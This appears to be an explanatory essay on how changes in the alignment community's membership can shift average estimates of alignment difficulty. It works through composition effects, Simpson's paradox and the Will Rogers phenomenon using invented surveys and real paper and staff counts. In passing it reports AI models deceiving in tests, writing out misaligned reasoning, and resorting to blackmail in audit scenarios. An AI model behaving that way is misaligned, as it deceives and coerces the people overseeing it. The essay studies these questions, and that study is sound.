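# How changes in who belongs to the alignment community shift average estimates of alignment difficulty

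## What an average estimate of alignment difficulty is

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. The alignment community is the loose group of people who do this work at companies, universities and nonprofits, or on their own. They disagree widely about how hard the problem is. Occasionally someone surveys them, or AI researchers at large, and combines the answers into an aggregate estimate of difficulty, usually a mean or a median. Readers tend to take a fall in this estimate as a sign of progress and a rise as a sign of worsening odds. Both readings assume that the group surveyed stayed roughly the same, and in a young, growing field it may not have.

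### Why some people call alignment hard and others solvable

*Core views on AI safety* (Anthropic, 2023) explains the basic worry with a chess analogy. A grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice cannot spot a grandmaster's. People who check AI systems today are roughly in the grandmaster's position. If a system became much more competent than human experts, they would be in the novice's position, and nobody could reliably tell whether the system was pursuing the wrong goals.

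Two senior researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, draw different conclusions from this. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) grants that most current models are fairly well aligned, but he worries that developers have so far met only the easy versions of the problem. For example, misaligned models have tended to write out their bad reasoning in readable text. He worries most about training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, because such tasks reward gathering resources and influence. When he wrote, developers had done little training of that kind.

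Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, reports that he has never been more optimistic. He relies mainly on automated audits, in which one model puts the model under test into a tempting situation and another grades the tested model's behaviour. Anthropic's models of November 2025 did much better on these audits than its models of May 2025, and simple additions to the training data reduced one kind of misbehaviour, which had included blackmail in test scenarios, to about zero. He concedes that aligning superhuman systems remains unsolved, but he thinks people can leave that to a model if they build one that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust, while they can still read its work. Hubinger likes the same plan, but he expects that the hard problems may arrive while humans still do much of the research, and that aligning the automated researcher could itself require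 solving some of them. The two agree on most of the observations and differ mainly over how far success with systems humans can read is evidence about systems they can't.

Others hold more extreme views on both sides. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit an AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would suffice, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it. By contrast, research scientists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, expect smarter-than-human AI to bring an unprecedented catastrophe if it arrives this decade, according to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024). The optimistic statements date from around the turn of 2026, before OpenAI dropped its planned GPT-6.1 Astra model because tests showed deception. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed that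 decision, and The Information's headline *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* expresses his view.

### The forms an estimate takes

People state their views on difficulty in at least three ways, and the numbers do not convert into one another.

One kind of difficulty estimate is the probability that technical work fails. Rob Bensinger of MIRI once predicted how colleagues would respond to the claim that researchers will fail to solve one or more technical safety problems, causing a permanent and drastic loss of future value. In *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), he instead asked how likely such a loss was "as a result of humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and told respondents to compare our world with one that made a huge effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working for 200 years. Someone who thinks alignment is easy will give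 a low answer, but so will someone who thinks it is impossible, because more research wouldn't help. Bensinger anticipated this and added a second question about the chance of such a loss occurring because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. One respondent answered 26% to the first question and 66% to the second, partly because they thought alignment might be impossible.

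Hubinger's estimates are narrower still, with a separate probability for each route to failure. At the start of 2024 he put 5–10% on models becoming catastrophically misaligned from pre-training alone (the stage in which a model learns to predict text), and by late 2025 he had lowered this to 1–5%. These figures are about as easy to compare as difficulty estimates get, because they come from the same person and concern the same route.

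A second form of estimate rates alignment against other problems. Chris Olah, also of Anthropic, drew a widely shared graph whose scale runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (a famous open question in computer science) to impossible. Hubinger thinks alignment could still be as hard as Apollo but doubts it is as hard as P versus NP. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in which AI researchers read a summary of Russell's argument that advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", then rated the problem from much easier to much harder than other problems in AI. In the 2023 round, 57% chose harder or much harder. Ratings like these avoid false precision, but if other problems in AI become easier, a respondent may move alignment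 from "as hard" to "harder" without any new thought about alignment.

The third form, and much the most common, is the probability of catastrophe, which people in the field call p(doom).

### Why the chance of catastrophe is only a stand-in

A catastrophe needs several things to go wrong, and the difficulty of alignment is one of them. Let B be the chance that someone builds a powerful enough system by a given date, and F the chance that nobody has a workable alignment method when they do. Let U be the chance that the builders fail to use a method that exists, H the chance that a misaligned system goes on to cause a catastrophe, and M the chance of a catastrophe by some other route, such as misuse. Then, roughly:

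P(catastrophe) = B × [F + (1 − F) × U] × H + M

F is the term that measures difficulty. Suppose two respondents both set B at 90%, H at 50% and M at zero. The first thinks alignment is fairly easy (F is 20%) but expects careless builders (U is 50%), which gives 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 27%. The second thinks alignment is hard (F is 60%) but expects diligent builders (U is zero), which also gives 27%. Their estimates of difficulty differ threefold, but their answers affect an average equally. If the first respondent were asked about a shorter period, in which the chance of anyone building the system is only 30%, the answer would drop to 9% with no change in their opinion of alignment.

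Real estimates differ in all of these terms. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026). But *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) points out that some people use p(doom) for any point in the indefinite future, and others count nuclear war and climate change in it. In one question, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that machines able to do every human task will exist at some point, which in effect sets B to one.

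Deployment and politics may matter even more. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, describes five levels of effort that governments and companies might make in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025). He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under the strongest effort and 75% when there is almost none, a more than tenfold difference with the same view of the technical problem. Nate Soares of MIRI, one of the field's best-known pessimists, called it "flatly false" that he was pessimistic because he thought the problem extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. In *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022), he blamed in large part the fact that almost nobody was working on the obstacles he considered central. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a reply to Hubinger, argues that even if the problem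 is only that hard, humanity probably still dies unless governments and developers take the risk more seriously.

The stand-in can also understate how hard someone thinks alignment is. One thesis in the computer scientist Boaz Barak's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) is that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. Someone who agrees would set H low, and could report a small chance of catastrophe while thinking alignment very hard. The terms are also not independent. A respondent to Bensinger's survey raised the possibility that alignment always requires giving up some capability, so that competition pushes developers to skip it. In that case, a harder problem raises U as well as F.

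Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, objects to the use of p(doom), partly because people with the same number may hold very different models of what will happen. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* (2025), a post on his objection, suggests asking for two numbers instead: the chance of doom if someone builds superintelligence soon with present techniques, and the chance all things considered. The first number would be closer to a measure of alignment difficulty. One commenter replied that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the first number could greatly overstate the risk. Another defended simply asking for the probability of AI takeover, since anyone who works on preventing a takeover should have a rough figure in mind. That seems right for planning, but the answers are a poor measure of alignment difficulty, because a new treaty could lower the average and a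 race between companies could raise it even if no respondent's view of the technical problem changed.

### Whose answers, and how to average them

An average estimate depends on whose estimates are included. In late 2026, Aaron Scher of MIRI cited the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) on TVW, Washington State's public-affairs channel, giving a median of about 10% for the chance that "this technology kills us all" (*The AI Regulation Debate*, 2026). Grace and colleagues report medians for 2023 of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, among researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, most of whom do not work on alignment.

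The alignment community proper was small until recently. Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, counted about 300 alignment researchers in the world and complained that many of them did theory with little connection to actual machine-learning models. Its older core worked in nonprofits or independently, in places such as MIRI, and that is the group whose views set the early tone. The people who joined later, the entrants, came mostly by three roads:

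- researchers who trained in mainstream machine learning and turned to alignment from there;
- academics, meaning professors and their students who took up alignment inside university departments;
- laboratory staff, whom AI companies employ to make their own models safe.

These labels overlap, and none of them shows when someone joined the community. Bensinger's 2021 mailing list of roughly 117 people already included people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Russell's centre at Berkeley, along with MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy. Hubinger works at a lab today, but he traces his main worry to a paper he co-wrote in 2019, and he gave feedback on the wording of the 2021 survey. He is therefore an incumbent, someone who was in the community before the newcomers. Sorting respondents by employer alone would misclassify people like him.

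The two usual ways to summarise a list of answers are the mean and the median. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, and the median is the middle answer when they are put in order. A few very high answers raise the mean without changing the median, which is why Bensinger's respondents had a mean of about 30% and a median of 20% on his first question. The two can also change differently over time. In ESPAI, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while the median stayed at 5%.

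Surveys can also be repeated in two ways. A repeated cross-section, such as ESPAI, puts the same questions to a fresh sample each time. It can show that the average changed, but not that any individual's estimate did, because it doesn't compare people's answers with their earlier ones. A panel, such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025, surveys the same people each time, so it measures individual changes directly. Panels are slower and more expensive, and members drop out.

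### The puzzle and the premises behind it

An average estimate of alignment difficulty can fall because people change their minds or because the community's membership changes. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. If more members lowered their estimates as he did, the average would fall. But if a hundred newcomers who put the chance of failure at 10% joined a hundred researchers who put it at 50%, the average would fall from 50% to 30% without anyone changing their mind. The part of a change in the average that comes from who is counted is the composition effect.

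Whether it explains any actual movement in the estimates is an empirical matter, and the explanation needs three premises:

1. **Membership changed.** The share of entrants in the community, or in the sample that stands for it, has to have grown between the two dates. Growth alone is not enough: if every group doubles, the average stays where it was.
2. **The groups differ.** Entrants have to give different estimates from incumbents on the same question. For a conclusion about alignment they also have to differ on difficulty itself. Entrants who merely expect more careful developers would lower an average p(doom) while agreeing with the incumbents about F.
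3. **The differences survive entry.** Newcomers read the older arguments and work beside people who hold them, and some may come round. If most do so within a year or two, the average dips and then recovers. If incumbents drift towards the newcomers instead, the average does fall for good, but part of the fall is then a genuine change of mind.

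## How an average moves when nobody changes their mind

If all three premises hold, the size of the composition effect is a matter of arithmetic.

### Shares times means

The mean of a whole community equals the sum of its groups' means, each multiplied by that group's share of the people. For three groups with shares s (which add up to one) and means m, the aggregate estimate A is:

A = s₁m₁ + s₂m₂ + s₃m₃

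Statisticians call the general rule the law of iterated expectation. *A Law of Iterated Expectation Primer for Causal Inference* (2026) describes the intuition as averaging the group means, with each weighted by the probability of its group. The rule holds exactly for any survey in which every respondent belongs to one and only one group. The total number of people doesn't appear in the rule, so A can change only if a group's share or mean changes.

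An invented survey can show how much a change in group shares can move the average on its own. It asks each person for the percentage chance that alignment fails, and all the numbers, including the group sizes, are fictional. In Year 1, 100 people answer: 60 incumbents, who all say 60%, 30 laboratory staff, who say 35%, and 10 academic entrants, who say 20%. In Year 2, 400 people answer: 80 incumbents (the same 60, plus 20 who ignored the first survey), 140 laboratory staff and 180 academics. Everyone gives the same answer that their group gave in Year 1.

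| Group | Answer | Year 1 people | Year 1 share × answer | Year 2 people | Year 2 share × answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incumbents | 60 | 60 | 0.60 × 60 = 36 | 80 | 0.20 × 60 = 12 |
| Laboratory staff | 35 | 30 | 0.30 × 35 = 10.5 | 140 | 0.35 × 35 = 12.25 |
| Academic entrants | 20 | 10 | 0.10 × 20 = 2 | 180 | 0.45 × 20 = 9 |
| Everyone | | 100 | **48.5** | 400 | **33.25** |

The mean falls by 15.25 points, almost a third, even though nobody changed their answer. There are more pessimists than before, but they now make up one in five respondents instead of three in five. Someone who saw only the two means could reasonably conclude that researchers had become much more optimistic.

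This pattern is called Yule's association paradox, after the statistician George Yule. It occurs when two things are related in the whole population but unrelated inside every subgroup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives the example of sleeping in one's clothes and waking up with a headache, which are linked overall but not among people who drank equally the night before. In the invented survey, answers are lower overall at the later date, but within each group the date makes no difference.

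When people join and nobody leaves, the change in the mean equals the newcomers' share of the enlarged group times the gap between their mean and the old mean. The 300 additional respondents in Year 2 make up three quarters of the total and average about 28.2, roughly 20.3 points below the old mean. Three quarters of that gap is the 15.25-point fall in the mean.

The shortcut also shows that newcomers can't shift the mean by more than the gap between their own mean and that of existing members, and that a small intake can't shift it much. If newcomers make up a tenth of the respondents and the mean falls by 15 points, composition could account for the whole drop only if the newcomers' mean were 150 points below the existing members', which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100. So if someone blames a large drop on new members, it helps to check how many joined before asking what they think.

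### Why the median can fall further

In the same example, the median falls 25 points, from 60 to 35. When respondents are ordered from lowest answer to highest, the first 40 people in Year 1 are 10 academics and 30 laboratory staff. The two middle people, the 50th and 51st, are both incumbents, so the median is 60. In Year 2, the first 180 people are academics and the next 140 are laboratory staff. The 200th and 201st people are laboratory staff, so the median is 35.

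The mean moves a little with every change in the groups' shares, but the median depends only on the middle answer. As long as incumbents are a majority, the median equals their answer. Once they lose their majority, it drops straight to the next group's answer. In a hypothetical survey between the two, with 80 incumbents, 40 laboratory staff and 30 academics, the mean would already be down to 45.3 while the median was still 60. Someone who followed only the median would see no change and then a sudden drop, although the membership had been shifting all along. If academics later became more than half of the respondents, the median would drop again, to 20.

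Real groups are not unanimous, so a real median would move gradually instead of jumping, but it can still fall much further than the mean. Suppose each group's answers are spread evenly from 10 points below its average to 10 points above. The means are the same as in the simple version, and the median falls from about 53 to about 29, a drop of 24 points, which is nearly as large as before. Few people hold opinions in the gap between the incumbents and everyone else, so the median has to move a long way to pass a modest number of respondents.

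The overall median is not the average of the groups' medians weighted by their shares. For the three groups in Year 1, that weighted average is 48.5, but the actual median is 60. The two differ because means are linear and quantiles are not, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (the median is the quantile with half the answers below it). Oaxaca and Blinder's original method for splitting a difference between two groups therefore covers only the mean. In *Decomposition Methods in Economics*, Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo survey the separate methods that quantiles require, which are messier but can be more informative. *Decomposition of Differences in Distribution under Sample Selection* (2022), which studies the gender wage gap, recommends quantiles for finding which parts of a population differ most, especially when the gaps at the top and bottom have opposite signs.

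A change in membership can move the median, even though a few extreme answers have little effect on it. When opinion falls into separate camps, as in the invented survey, the median can shift more than the mean. It makes sense to publish both, along with the full distribution of answers.

### Simpson's paradox

Now suppose that people do change their minds. Between the two surveys everyone becomes more worried and raises their answer by 5 points, so incumbents say 65%, laboratory staff 40% and academics 25%. The Year 2 mean is then:

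0.20 × 65 + 0.35 × 40 + 0.45 × 25 = 38.25

The mean still falls from 48.5 to 38.25, even though estimates rose in every group and for every person who answered twice. The median also falls, from 60 to 40.

This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears in every subgroup disappears or reverses when the subgroups are pooled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karl Pearson and Yule pointed it out around 1900, but it is named after Edward Simpson, who published a short paper on it in 1951. In Simpson's example of a medical treatment, about 61% of treated men recovered, against 57% of untreated men, and 44% of treated women recovered, against 40% of untreated women. Over all patients, exactly half recovered in both the treated and untreated groups, because women were less likely to recover either way and made up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated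 ones.

Changes over time in who belongs to a population produce the same result, and the American school system is a closer parallel to the alignment community. Between 1992 and 2012, the average mathematics score of American 17-year-olds fell by a point, while the averages of white, black and Hispanic students all rose slightly. Brookings' *When average isn't good enough* explains that the share of white students fell from 75% to 57%, while the share of Hispanic students, whose average was lower, rose from 7% to 22%. Medians can shift in the same way. After inflation, the median earnings of men aged 25 to 44 fell by about $1,000 between 1982 and 2013, yet no racial group's median fell, and the median for white men rose by more than $3,000.

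Several conditions have to hold for a reversal:

- The shares must change. If each group made up the same share of respondents in both years, the overall mean could only rise when every group's mean rose.
- The groups with lower answers must gain share. If the incumbents had grown fastest, the new mix would have pushed the mean up along with the opinions.
- The two years' answers must overlap. An overall mean always lies between the lowest and the highest group mean. If even the academics had answered more than 60% in Year 2, the mean would have had to rise, whatever the mix.
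- The change in mix must outweigh the change in opinion. The mix alone takes 15.25 points off the mean in the example, so any uniform rise smaller than that still leaves the mean lower than before.

When the answers do overlap, some combination of group sizes will always produce a reversal, but this doesn't make reversals common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman (2009) that put the chance at 3% or less in randomly generated tables, and adds that how useful this figure is depends on whether the sampling assumptions suit real data. They probably don't suit a young field whose growth comes mostly from a few sources. Milder distortions, in which the overall mean rises less than any single group's mean, are more frequent than full reversals.

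The falling overall average and the rising group averages are both correct. The best single guess at a randomly chosen Year 2 respondent's answer is 38.25. But to know whether people who had thought about the problem in Year 1 found the next year's evidence reassuring, a reader needs the changes within groups, and in the example the group averages rose.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl proved that an action that raises the probability of an event in every subgroup must also raise it in the whole population, provided that the action doesn't change how people are distributed over the subgroups. Suppose an alarming test result raises everyone's estimate of alignment difficulty by 5 points. If the community's membership stays the same, the average must rise too. But the same result might also prompt hundreds of people to take up alignment work. If most of them have lower estimates than the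 existing members, the average can fall even though everyone's estimate rose.

### The Will Rogers phenomenon

People can also cross from one group into another, and then both groups' averages can move in the same direction. Suppose, again as an invention, that 100 people who put the chance of failure at 50% form the alignment community, and that 1,000 machine-learning researchers with an average of 10% form the wider field. One hundred of the researchers then move into alignment. They are more worried than their colleagues, at 20%, but much less worried than the people they join. The two averages become:

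- **Alignment community:** (100 × 50 + 100 × 20) / 200 = 35
- **Wider field:** (1,000 × 10 − 100 × 20) / 900 ≈ 8.9

Both averages are lower than before. If one team surveyed alignment researchers and another surveyed the rest of the field, both would find falling pessimism and might take each other's results as confirmation. The average of all 1,100 people is still 13.6.

When people move from one group to another, both groups' averages rise if the movers' average is above that of the group they join and below that of the group they leave. Both fall if these conditions are reversed. Stander and Stander, in *A simple method for correcting for the Will Rogers phenomenon*, give the exact conditions for a single mover and an example with birds on an island. Three birds in the north weigh 1, 2 and 3 units, and three in the south weigh 4, 5 and 6. When the bird that weighs 4 flies north, the northern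 average rises from 2 to 2.5 and the southern average from 5 to 5.5, although no bird's weight has changed.

The Will Rogers phenomenon gets its name from a joke, often credited to the comedian, that migrants from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states. Alvan Feinstein, an American clinician, and two colleagues brought the idea into medicine in *The Will Rogers phenomenon* (1985). They compared lung cancer patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. The later patients were more likely to survive six months in each of the three main stages. But they had undergone new kinds of scan, which revealed small spreads of cancer that doctors would earlier have missed and so moved some patients from a less advanced stage to a more advanced one. These patients were sicker than most of those they left and healthier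 than most of those they joined, so survival rates improved in every stage without any change in individual outcomes.

The averages can change even if nobody changes jobs, because, as Stander and Stander note, redefining the groups has the same effect. When doctors switched to a new edition of a staging system for breast cancer, 323 of 3,147 patients in one cohort went from stage 2 to stage 3. Five-year survival rose from 82.9% to 86.1% in stage 2 and from 50.6% to 59.0% in stage 3. Similarly, a surveyor might start to count engineers who work on model safety as alignment researchers. If there are 100 of these engineers and their average estimate is 20%, the two averages fall exactly as they did when 100 people changed jobs.

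One way to detect this effect is to pool the groups, since moving people between them doesn't change the pooled average. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure*, a paper on lung cancer surgery, notes that stage migration can distort comparisons within stages but not survival in the whole cohort. *Will Rogers revisited*, a study of 3,592 patients with colorectal cancer, found that patients lived longer when pathologists had examined more lymph nodes. The same pattern held in the whole population, so migration between stages could not fully explain it. Likewise, if the pooled average of the alignment community and the wider field fell over some period, people moving between the two could not have caused it.

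The pooled average has to weight each person equally, not each group. Giving the averages for "safety experts" and "AI experts" equal weight would produce 30 before the move and about 22 after it, so opinion would again appear to have become more optimistic.

Even a correct pooled figure can mislead. In Feinstein's data, total survival also rose, partly because the later patients were at a more favourable point in their illness when their survival began to be counted. When patients were instead sorted by their symptoms, which new scans could not alter, the two cohorts had similar survival rates. Opinions can be treated the same way by sorting the 1,100 people by where they worked in Year 1, which gives averages of 50 and 10 on both dates.

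Movement between groups can also lower both groups' averages while people's own estimates rise. Stander and Stander show a similar effect with an invented migration between two economies, in which average income falls in both but rises overall. The same happens here if each of the 1,100 people also becomes one point more pessimistic. The community's average is then 36 and the field's about 9.9, both below the original 50 and 10, but the pooled average rises to 14.6.

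The community's average falls by 15 points and the field's by about one, because the 100 people who move are half of the enlarged community but only a tenth of the field. An ordinary survey could not detect a one-point change in the field's average, so the Will Rogers phenomenon would mostly look like a fall in the community's average alone. The phenomenon is more likely to mislead people when the two groups are similar in size, such as two research communities that exchange members.

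### Entrants who agree with incumbents

If newcomers have the same distribution of answers as existing members, there is no composition effect, however many join. If they match only the mean, the median can still move. Suppose the original 100 members have a mean of 48.5% and a median of 60%, and 300 people join who all answer 48.5%. The mean stays the same, but the median falls to 48.5% because the newcomers now hold the middle answers. A study that found no difference between the mean answers of newcomers and existing members would therefore not rule out a composition effect on the median, which many surveys publish first.

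### Departures without arrivals

Departures alone can move the average. If half of the 60 incumbents in Year 1 retired or stopped answering surveys, the mean of the remaining 70 people would be 43.6, about five points lower. The median would drop to 35.

Departures can also push an average up. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2007) compared this process to a method of cooling atoms. Physicists trap a cloud of atoms behind an energy barrier that only the fastest can cross. Each atom that escapes takes an unusually large amount of energy with it, so the cloud gets colder. He suggested that a similar process might make groups more fanatical. If the doubters leave, the remaining members are more fervent on average, though none of them has changed.

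People who decide that alignment is easy have less reason to keep working on it, as Garriga-Alonso's resignation illustrates. Suppose 10 of the laboratory staff in the Year 1 sample come to think that the problem is nearly solved, and quit. The mean for the other 90 people is 50, so the average difficulty estimate rises from 48.5 even though the only people who changed their minds became more optimistic.

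In the second quarter of 2020, as the pandemic closed much of the American economy, median weekly earnings of full-time workers were 10.4% higher than a year earlier. Crust, Daly and Hobijn (2020), in *The Illusion of Wage Growth*, attribute most of the spike to low-paid workers who lost their jobs and so dropped out of the figures. In their example, a restaurant owner pays herself $75,000 and two servers $27,000 each. When she lays off the servers, average earnings at the restaurant rise from $43,000 to $75,000, though nobody has had a raise. Among people who had stayed in full-time work for the whole year, earnings growth was almost 8 percentage points lower than the published figure. Crust, Daly and Hobijn also warned that the distortion would reverse when low-paid workers returned. An alignment survey could show the same pattern if a group stopped answering for a year or two and then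 came back.

### When the shift in membership hides a real change

People usually cite composition effects to explain away a change in an average, but these effects can hide a change in opinion just as easily. If every group in the invented survey had raised its answer by 15.25 points, the Year 2 mean would have been 48.5, the same as in Year 1. A reader who saw only the mean would have concluded that opinion was stable, even though everyone who answered both surveys had become much more worried.

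More often the effect hides only part of the change. Wainer (1986), in *Minority Contributions to the Sat Score Turnaround*, found that since 1980 scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, had risen by 8 points among white test-takers and 15 among other test-takers, but by only 7 overall. In the 2020 wage figures, the effect reversed the direction of the change. The published series showed that growth in median earnings had sped up by 6.4 percentage points since the end of 2019, but among workers who kept their jobs it had slowed by 2.4 points.

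Changes in membership can also mask a fall in individual estimates. Imagine that after a year of good results, all 100 people in the original sample lower their answers by 10 points, bringing their mean to 38.5. In the same year, 100 people frightened by news reports join and answer 60%. The combined mean is 49.25, slightly higher than the original 48.5.

Looking at each group separately doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the mix of people within a group can also change. Suppose that the 30 laboratory staff in Year 1 are 15 safety researchers who say 45% and 15 product engineers who say 25%, which gives their average of 35%. By Year 2 everyone in both teams has become 5 points more worried, so the answers are 50% and 30%. But the laboratories have hired mostly product engineers, and their 140 staff now include 35 safety researchers and 105 engineers. The average is still 35%.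 A surveyor who sorted respondents only by employer would conclude that opinion in the laboratories had not moved, although everyone who worked there in both years had become more pessimistic. Sorting the staff by team would reveal the rise, but each team might also contain subgroups whose proportions had changed.

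## How the membership of the alignment community has changed

The examples so far used invented membership figures because real ones are hard to find, as nobody keeps a register of the alignment community. To test the premise that newcomers make up a growing share of it, people have had to use proxies, mostly the number of safety papers at conferences or of staff at organisations known for safety work. Both counts have risen a lot in recent years, but one has risen many times faster than the other.

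### Safety papers at machine-learning conferences

A research project in 2026 classified all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019. It used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to assign each paper one main subject based on its title and abstract: AI safety (meaning frontier systems and misalignment), truthfulness, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The model labelled 2,328 papers as AI safety.

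| Conference year | Labelled as safety | All papers accepted | Safety as a percentage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (no NeurIPS yet) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The conferences more than quadrupled in size between 2019 and 2025, so the last column is the better guide. Safety's share rose about 25-fold, and its biggest proportional jump came between 2023 and 2024.

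Who wrote these papers matters more for the composition effect. The project then searched the full text of the safety papers for known safety organisations, fellowships and funders, and a language model checked each match. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a tie to at least one of them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did, or 16%. The number of papers with a tie grew 30-fold, while the number without one grew from 4 to 804. The established organisations published more every year, but their share of safety papers fell.

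The 2019 share is based on only nine papers, but even if two of the five tied papers were mislabelled, it would still be a third, twice the 2026 share. Correcting for the tenth or so of affiliations that the project's makers think they missed would raise the 2026 share only to 17% or 18%.

A bigger problem is that a tie to the list is a poor sign of who is an incumbent. The list includes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so a paper by someone who joined one of their safety teams last year counts as tied, while an independent researcher who has worked on alignment for a decade without a grant from a listed funder counts as an outsider. The 2019 base also leaves out most of what the older community wrote, since much of it appeared as blog posts, forum posts and reports. The project presents its figures as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, and they are much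 stronger evidence of that than of who belongs to the alignment community.

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found nearly the same trend in 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including the same three. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025, with shares of 1.5% in 2023 and 4.0% in 2024. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it appears because both projects used DeepSeek models and gave them only titles and abstracts. However, Silva also ran a sample through Gemma 4, a model from another family, which made the same first-stage decision to keep or drop a paper 98% of the time. Where the two models differed on any label, a human reader sided with the original model in 96 of 131 cases.

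The models can apply a debatable definition consistently. Silva deliberately chose a narrow one, based on the risks that trigger action in AI companies' safety frameworks, and left out general robustness and explainability. Even so, 72% of the papers Silva counts as safety research are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Scheming, control, dangerous capabilities and biological risk account for only 28 of the 2,182 papers. Many of the people who wrote the other papers may never have thought of themselves as alignment researchers, and a survey of the alignment community might not have included them.

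### From papers to people

The number of papers can grow because there are more authors or because each author writes more, and language models have made writing faster. For computer science as a whole, *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) attributes nearly all the long-run growth to more authors, and this remained true from 2022 to 2025, when researchers quickly took up AI writing tools. If safety research followed the same pattern, most of its additional papers came from additional authors. Some of these entrants to alignment were new to research, while others had published for years on other subjects.

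Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted authors directly. They searched the papers of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 for safety and ethics keywords and had a language model filter the matches. Their definition of safety is broader than Silva's. They found 9,634 authors whose papers matched only safety keywords. Of these, 87% had one paper in the dataset, and the other 1,233 had two or more.

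The number of safety authors falls by a factor of almost eight if membership requires a second paper, but that probably exaggerates the drop. An author with several papers has more chances to match an ethics keyword, and Roytburg and Miller move any safety author who matches one to a mixed category, which includes 2,328 repeat authors. The number of people who have written repeatedly about safety is therefore somewhere between 1,233 and 3,561. These figures are totals for the whole period, so they don't measure how fast the group grew.

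### Staff at safety organisations

The most cited headcount comes from a LessWrong post, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimates that about 600 people work full time on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Its author's 2022 estimates were about 300 and 100. Aschenbrenner's figure of 300 alignment researchers in 2023 is consistent with the 2022 estimate for technical work.

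The author listed the 70 technical safety organisations they could find, looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn and research output, and made what they called an intuitive guess at its staff numbers. The guesses for the 67 organisations still active add up to 604 full-time staff. For earlier years, the author assumed that each organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025. Google DeepMind, for instance, is counted as having 30 safety researchers from its founding in 2010.

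Under that assumption, existing organisations can't grow, so all the growth in the list comes from new ones. Organisations on the list that existed by the end of 2022 add up to 386 staff, which implies that the field grew about 1.6-fold in three years, from 386 to 604, rather than from 300 to 600. Staff of organisations founded since 2022 make up 40% of the 2025 total. The list also records two closures in 2024 that removed part of the old core, MIRI's technical research and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with 10 people each.

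The same assumption distorts the share of laboratory staff. The entries for Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI come to 85 people, or 22% of the 2022 total. In 2025, with a small team at Meta added, the laboratories have 90 people, or 15%. This decline is hard to believe, because Ryan Kidd, who helps run the fellowship programme MATS, said in a January 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year. If Anthropic's 40 staff tripled once, the laboratories' share would rise from 15% to 25%.

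Readers of the post raised other problems. One recalled at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI in 2015, where the model gave about 50, and the author agreed that 50 was too high. Another noticed that the author's estimates for past years had gone up between the two posts. The 2022 post estimated fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2025 post estimated more than 100. This reader suggested that researchers tend to get noticed years after they start, and that the current figure might be too low by 50–100%. The author replied that the change in method explained part of the increase. Both objections suggest that the field grew faster than the list shows, since the first lowers the 2015 figure and the second raises the current one.

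The list probably undercounts universities the most. It has 16 academic groups with roughly 130 staff, far fewer than Roytburg and Miller's thousands of authors. It has 10 technical staff at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there put the number at about 18 and thought that many Chinese groups were missing. The list also leaves out people who do safety work part of the time or call it something else.

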